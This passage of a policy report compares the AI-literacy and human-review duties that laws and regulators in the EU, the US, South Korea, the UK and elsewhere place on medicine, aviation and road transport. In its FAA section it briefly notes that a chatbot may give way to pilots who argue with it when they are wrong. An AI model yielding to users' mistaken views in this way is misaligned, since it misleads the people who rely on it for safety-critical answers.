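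For now, the AI Act requires the hospital to take only literacy measures in both situations, although the doctor may have much less information about the chatbot's errors. Other laws cover some of what the Act leaves out. If the doctor types in details that identify the patient, EU data protection law applies, and Cabral notes that it may separately require the hospital to train staff. Medical device law and the doctor's professional duties also apply.

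### Who enforces Article 4?

National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, have had the power to enforce Article 4 since early August 2026. They can investigate and order changes, but Cabral points out that the Act's own list of fines doesn't include a breach of Article 4.

The amended Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, and these can include administrative fines. Where the Act sets no fine itself, the penalty a hospital faces therefore depends on its country. For breaches of Article 26, the Act sets a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller firms. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

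The amendment also created an odd difference in the penalties employers can face. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as with ChatGPT. It can fine these providers for any breach of the Act, including breaches that the general list leaves out. A chatbot company that neglected its own staff's AI literacy could face a fine at the €15 million or 3% level, while a hospital that bought the chatbot would face only the penalties in national law for the same failure.

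Private claims are possible, and Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* notes that they could begin even before regulators had their powers. Cabral expects claimants to struggle to prove causation. A misdiagnosed patient would have to show that better training would have prevented the error, and the research on AI courses offers little support for such a claim.

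### The United States and South Korea

No US federal law requires private employers in general to train staff in AI or to have a person review its output. But in memorandum M-25-21 (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to train the people who operate "high-impact" AI and to provide suitable human oversight. Diagnosis is presumed to be high-impact, so the rules can apply to doctors in veterans' hospitals but not to those in private ones.

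States have added narrower duties. A 2025 Texas law, House Bill 3512, requires yearly AI training for state and local government employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their work. California privacy rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that makes significant decisions about people without real human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

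California's rules give businesses a reason to provide competent reviewers, because the rules don't cover decisions that such a person reviews. The EU requires a competent reviewer for the use of a high-risk system, but the system still counts as high-risk when there is one. California's rules will affect the state's hospitals less than other businesses, because its privacy law exempts many non-profit organisations and much medical information.

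South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU model. It requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes some systems used in healthcare, but it sets no general duty to train people who use AI at work. The supervision duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A hospital that only uses a diagnostic product it has bought would normally count as a user, so the duty would stay with the supplier. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

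## What do regulators of medicine, aviation and road transport require?

No regulator in these fields appears to require professionals to practise catching a language model's errors. Aviation regulators have the most detailed plans for AI, but most are still proposals. In medicine, binding rules mostly cover products and records, and staff training on AI is largely left to voluntary guidance. Road transport authorities require carmakers to tell drivers what assistance systems can't do, and a few set qualifications for people who supervise driverless cars remotely.

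### What already binds an airline

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law, which treats AI like any other equipment. Airlines must train their pilots on the aircraft they fly and the procedures they use, whether or not the equipment contains AI.

LLMs are most likely to reach the cockpit through the tablets that crews use to read manuals and calculate take-off speeds. Under EU rules on these "electronic flight bags", a commercial airline needs approval for any application that could affect safety, even slightly, and must set procedures and training for it. An LLM that answered crews' questions from the manuals would probably need this approval. The rules don't specify what the training should contain, so an hour on basic operation might be enough.

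### EASA's four levels

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sorts AI into four levels by how much of the work people hand over to it. It described the levels in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The rerouting examples below are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example: a storm on the route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Cleans up weather data in the background |
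| 1 | Supports a person who is gathering information or deciding | Suggests three ways round the storm |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Loads a new route, which the pilot can cancel |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Changes course by itself |

The upper levels have subdivisions. A training manager explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that, for example, a person can still override the AI at Level 3A but not at Level 3B.

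The level depends on the task, so the same LLM could be at Level 1 when it answers a dispatcher's question and Level 2 when it files the new flight plan. The level also doesn't measure danger, since a wrong minimum altitude from a Level 1 assistant could kill everyone on board if the crew believed it. EASA told Halldale that it would therefore adjust its requirements to the possible effect on safety as well as the level.

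### What has EASA proposed so far?

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A planned second proposal would apply them to particular areas, such as flight operations and air traffic control.

Neither of EASA's two proposals is binding yet. EASA planned the second for 2026. As of 10 September, it had not published that proposal or responded to comments on the first, whose comment period closed in March, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

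The second proposal will probably matter more for training. EASA's plan for the rulemaking, known as RMT.0742, lists aircrew, air traffic controllers and training organisations among those it expects the rulemaking to affect. The first proposal addresses the expertise that industry and authorities will need, but only in general terms. Its specifications follow a part of the AI Act that covers how providers design a system for human oversight. The duty to assign trained people to that oversight is in a later part, which the Act does not require EASA to take into account. EASA would have to propose an equivalent duty for airlines on its own initiative.

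EASA's first proposal on AI in aviation mostly excludes language models. It covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025).

The proposal would also ban certified systems from learning while in service. Developers would have to train a new version separately and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. This would be a problem for an airline that used a vendor's online LLM if the vendor updated it without notice.

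### The concept paper

EASA also publishes a concept paper to develop ideas before turning them into rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, already advised organisations to adapt end users' training and licensing to AI, but did not specify training hours or a test.

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post by mefby summarising the opening chapters, reports that the draft also covers LLMs. Developers could use an off-the-shelf model only where a failure would have limited consequences, and only after carefully evaluating the model's performance.

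According to the same summary, the draft offers two ways to oversee Level 3 systems. A person could watch remotely and step in when the system raises an alert, or a separate "operational oversight system" could monitor it. Neither works well for an LLM's fluent wrong answers, which may not trigger an alert and may also get past a second system.

Another idea in the draft is to run systems in "shadow operations" to collect data from real work before anyone relies on them. The Kenyan clinics did something similar when AI Consult ran silently for half the clinicians. An airline could use such a period to learn where an assistant makes errors, and then build training around them.

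### When can an airline skip qualifying a tool?

Much of the software in aviation is used on the ground, by people such as maintenance engineers, dispatchers and safety analysts, and EASA has been handling these tools separately. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists AI-based tools and rulemaking as separate strands of work.

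EASA's September 2026 paper suggests when these tools need "qualification", meaning evidence that a tool is dependable enough for its job. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a degree that matches the risk.

This is a discussion paper, so it creates no duty, but the idea is familiar in aviation. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or shortens a required step and nobody verifies its output in the required way.

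Suppose a maintenance engineer asks an LLM how tightly to fasten a bolt. A wrong answer wastes a little of her time if she checks the approved manual before tightening the bolt. But if she uses the LLM's figure without checking it, the LLM has in effect become part of the maintenance process, and someone needs to know how often it is wrong.

The word "fully" narrows the exception. An analyst who asks an LLM to summarise 40 safety reports can check everything in the summary by opening the eight reports it cites. But to confirm that nothing important is missing, she has to read the other 32, which takes another 96 minutes at three minutes each. For tasks like this, full verification uses up most of the time saved, so the choice is often between qualifying the tool and using it only as a second reader.

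Employers could also be tempted to rely on the exception because writing "staff verify all output" in a procedure takes much less work than qualifying an LLM. A company could write this without giving staff time to check the output. An authority that accepted the exception would need to confirm that the checking happens, for example through audits.

EASA seems aware of this problem. It writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks for a clear and workable human role that includes training, responsibility, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants whether this role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. These questions are better than asking whether a person is present, but EASA does not yet define what counts as an acceptable answer.

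### The FAA: one notice for staff and a plan for aircraft

In the United States, the document that most directly requires human review is the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), also known as Notice 1370.52. It applies to the agency's own employees and contractors, not to airline pilots or dispatchers.

An FAA notice that took effect on 23 March 2025, with a cancellation date one year later, allows staff to use only approved generative AI software and requires them to discuss their use of it with their manager. They may not cite its output as direct evidence or authority for a decision. Staff are responsible for reviewing content before publication, and a human must review all output for validity, accuracy and completeness. The notice does not require anyone to be trained.

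The FAA employs most civilian air traffic controllers in the United States, so the notice covered them. A controller who asked a chatbot to explain a procedure would have needed an approved tool. But the notice is an office IT policy and has no provisions for someone who must decide in seconds.

The FAA has a plan for AI in aircraft but no AI-specific rule. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the principle that existing safety requirements apply to AI unless they prove inadequate. Under the roadmap, problems in how people work with AI should count as ordinary human factors problems unless the AI adds a new kind of risk. On this view, the FAA's existing rules on automation and crew training already address many of these problems.

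That works well for AI that behaves like an autopilot, with known modes and malfunctions. The roadmap warns that safety depends on pilots understanding that the system is not another human "with whom they can reason or negotiate". A chatbot's conversational format encourages users to reason and negotiate with it, and it may give way when they are wrong. This seems to be one of the new risks the FAA allows for, and training based on modes and malfunctions would not prepare pilots for it.

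### What do pilots want?

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) want tighter limits than EASA has proposed. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper of December 2025, has these main demands on the pilot's role:

- AI should offer the pilot options, never a single fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is.
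- The pilot chooses an option or none, starts any action, and can override automation that an AI system feeds.
- AI must meet the same certification standards as other aircraft systems.
- Investigators must be able to reconstruct what the system showed a person at any moment.
- Pilots should receive dedicated training in using AI, including how to challenge its output, while keeping their own skills.

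The associations also consider "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance, because nobody can trace how they reach a decision. This is also largely true of current LLMs, which nobody can fully trace. If regulators applied this standard strictly, they would exclude LLMs from all three areas, and even the maintenance engineer could not use one to search manuals.

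ECA told Halldale that regulators should not grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. EASA's Level 2 allows such authority under human oversight. The associations argue that shared decisions blur responsibility, and that people may then act to avoid blame instead of choosing the best outcome. However, autopilots already act on their own while a pilot monitors them. The disagreement depends largely on whether a person can notice an error and intervene in time, which will vary with the task. For example, a pilot has longer to reconsider a route than to stop a wrong descent.

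Pilots' obvious interest in remaining in charge doesn't make their demands wrong. Their demand for options has the weakest support. A list of diagnoses seemed to increase anchoring among radiologists, so developers should test lists of options on pilots before treating them as a safeguard. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, was a finalist in an EASA competition this September and would be a good candidate for such a test.

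### The FDA's test: could the clinician review the basis?

In the United States, the main question for medical software is whether the law counts it as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support for health professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
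2. It displays or analyses medical information, for example from a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on it.

These conditions are binding. The FDA explains how it interprets them in its nonbinding January 2026 guidance on decision support software. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that vendors state who the software is for and what data it needs, describe in plain language how it works and how they validated it, and point out missing or unusual patient data.

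The FDA does not think software can meet the fourth condition when a decision is urgent, because the professional won't have time to review anything. But the 2026 version is less strict than its predecessor in one respect. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends just that option, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

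A doctor might ask an LLM tool which antibiotic to give a patient with weak kidneys. If the tool names a drug and a dose, links to the passage in the guideline, and displays the kidney result it used, she can review all of it in a minute. If it instead writes three persuasive paragraphs about its reasoning, she can check less despite the extra reading, because an LLM's explanation need not reflect how it produced the answer. Only the first version clearly allows review, though a vendor could claim that both do.

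EASA's suggestion resembles the FDA's test, but EASA would excuse a tool from qualification when someone actually verifies its output. The FDA's exemption depends on whether the professional could review the basis for the output, and on what the vendor intends, so a tool can be exempt even if most doctors never review that basis. AHRQ, another US health agency, cautions that this arrangement assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

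The exemption does not require training. When software does count as a device, the FDA can require it, and has done so for AI that screens photographs of the eye for disease. The makers must provide a training programme on taking good images and test how it affects users' performance. The rule does not cover how well anyone checks the software's output. Still, it shows that a regulator can demand both proof that training took place and evidence that it works.

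### Who trains hospital staff?

The most specific American advice on training comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In September 2025 they published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends training suited to each person's role and tools, along with general AI literacy across the organisation. It also covers monitoring tools after they are introduced and reporting safety problems confidentially.

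The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation. The two organisations planned to follow it with practical handbooks and a voluntary certification. Unless the certifiers asked for test results, a certificate would show only that a hospital had a training programme.

Some countries have binding rules on training that predate LLMs. In Germany, only people with suitable training, or suitable knowledge and experience, may use medical devices at work. They generally need instruction in how to handle each device unless they already know a similar one or the device is self-explanatory. These rules cover LLM products that count as medical devices but not general chatbots, so a doctor who uses both may get instruction only on the medical device.

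### NHS England's rules for AI scribes

In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on AI scribes for hospitals and general practices. It combines advice with duties that come from elsewhere.

The guidance distinguishes products that only transcribe speech from those that use generative AI to summarise it. The second kind is likely to be a medical device, which the supplier must register with the UK medicines and devices regulator. In the United States, a product that only drafts notes is usually not regulated as a device, so the same product can be subject to device regulation in one country but not the other.

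NHS organisations must also follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, when they introduce health software. It requires them to identify hazards, record how they control them, and have a qualified clinician oversee the process. If an AI scribe might leave out an allergy, for example, the organisation has to say what will stop the omission from harming a patient. It will often name training and clinician review.

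Under the guidance, organisations should train users, and clinicians should review and correct a draft before acting on it or saving it to the record. The guidance includes no figure for how many errors this review catches. If a safety officer writes "the clinician checks the note" in the hazard log, the hospital could test that claim, for instance by planting omissions in practice notes.

### State laws that require review

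Several US states legally require clinicians to review AI output. The most direct example is Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. Under this law, practitioners may use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, if they review all records created with AI under the Texas Medical Board's standards for records. They must also tell patients about this use of AI.

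The rule applies to practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, so it is less clear whether it covers an AI scribe that only drafts the note. A cautious clinician would review those notes anyway, because she signs them.

In August 2025, Illinois enacted a law on AI in psychotherapy that bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan or recommendation that AI generates.

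California gives health providers an incentive to pay for human review of AI-written messages. Since January 2025, health facilities and practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The statute doesn't define how careful that review must be. If a nurse approves 60 messages an hour, all of them can go out without the disclaimer, and patients lose their only indication that the answer may have received little human thought.

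None of these laws requires the reviewer to be trained in AI. Legislators seem to have assumed that a licence is enough, but licensed physicians missed many of the planted errors in the trials with written cases.

### What must car makers tell drivers?

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, is the nearest thing to an international rule on driver assistance. It covers systems that control steering and speed together while the driver remains responsible. It binds manufacturers who seek approval under it in countries that apply it, including EU countries. The United States does not use this approval system.

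A manufacturer must give drivers clear and accessible information, in addition to the owner's manual, about what a driver-assistance system can do, its limits and the driver's remaining responsibilities. It must not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about its capabilities or level of automation. The car must also monitor whether the driver is paying attention and give increasingly urgent warnings if not.

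The regulation does not require drivers to take a course or show that they understood the information. The driving studies suggest that many drivers will forget what they read, and that those watching the road may still fail to act in time.

The tests in Regulation 171 measure how a car behaves, whatever technology it uses. The same rules therefore apply to older software and to a vision-language-action model that steers under the driver's supervision. The regulation does not cover a chat assistant in the dashboard, because the assistant controls neither steering nor speed. If the assistant tells a lorry driver that the lorry will fit under a bridge, only the ordinary rules on distraction and the driver's responsibility for the vehicle apply.

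China has separate rules for what it calls combined driver assistance. In February 2025, two Chinese authorities told manufacturers to inform users about a system's limits and not to present driver assistance as self-driving. That September, the industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard, planned to start in 2027, that would require cars to check that drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. As in the UN regulation, most of the obligations fall on the manufacturer.

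### Training for people who drive for a living

EU law requires professional lorry and bus drivers to take 35 hours of further training every five years after they qualify. The syllabus includes how to use electronic safety devices, such as automatic emergency braking, and other approved automation.

This is the clearest binding training duty in road transport, but the 35 hours must also cover subjects such as fuel use, loading and working time. A driver can complete the course without practising on the system in her cab. The duty does not cover most taxi drivers or professional van drivers.

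An EU directive of October 2025 adds driver assistance to what learner drivers must know to get a licence. Member states have until late 2028 to put it into national law. People who already hold a licence won't have to learn about driver assistance.

### Who may supervise a driverless car?

Germany has unusually demanding rules for people who supervise driverless vehicles. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre.

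The procedure resembles checking an LLM's advice. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it has to propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to approve it. The vehicle must also not carry out an instruction that would endanger people, so the supervisor and the vehicle can each stop a mistake by the other.

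A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering. The manufacturer must offer training on how the vehicle works and on the supervisor's duties.

An engineering degree helps someone understand why a sensor failed, but it less obviously helps them recognise a misleading request within seconds. Practice with such requests would be more relevant, and the German rules do not require it.

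California emphasises training more, requiring companies that test driverless cars there to maintain a training programme for remote operators and certify that each one has completed enough training to do the job safely. Operators must also hold the right class of licence for the vehicle. Each company decides what counts as enough training, so it can design exercises around its own car's mistakes, but it can also set a low standard.

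### The fields compared

The table counts only duties that bind someone now, except where it says otherwise.

| Field | Who must be trained | In what | Who checks the output | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Pilots and controllers | Their equipment and procedures; AI-specific training is only proposed | The pilot, controller or engineer who uses it | Binding rules on LLMs; practice with wrong advice |
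| Medicine | Users of medical devices in some countries, such as Germany; elsewhere mostly a recommendation | Safe use of the device | The clinician, by law in Texas for records made with AI in diagnosis | Any measure of how many errors clinicians catch |
| Driving | EU lorry and bus drivers | A broad syllabus that includes safety systems | The driver, whom the car monitors | Practice on the system in the cab; rules on advice from chat assistants |
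| Remote supervision | Remote operators in California tests; German supervisors also need a technical qualification | The vehicle and the operator's duties | The remote worker | A test with misleading requests from the vehicle |
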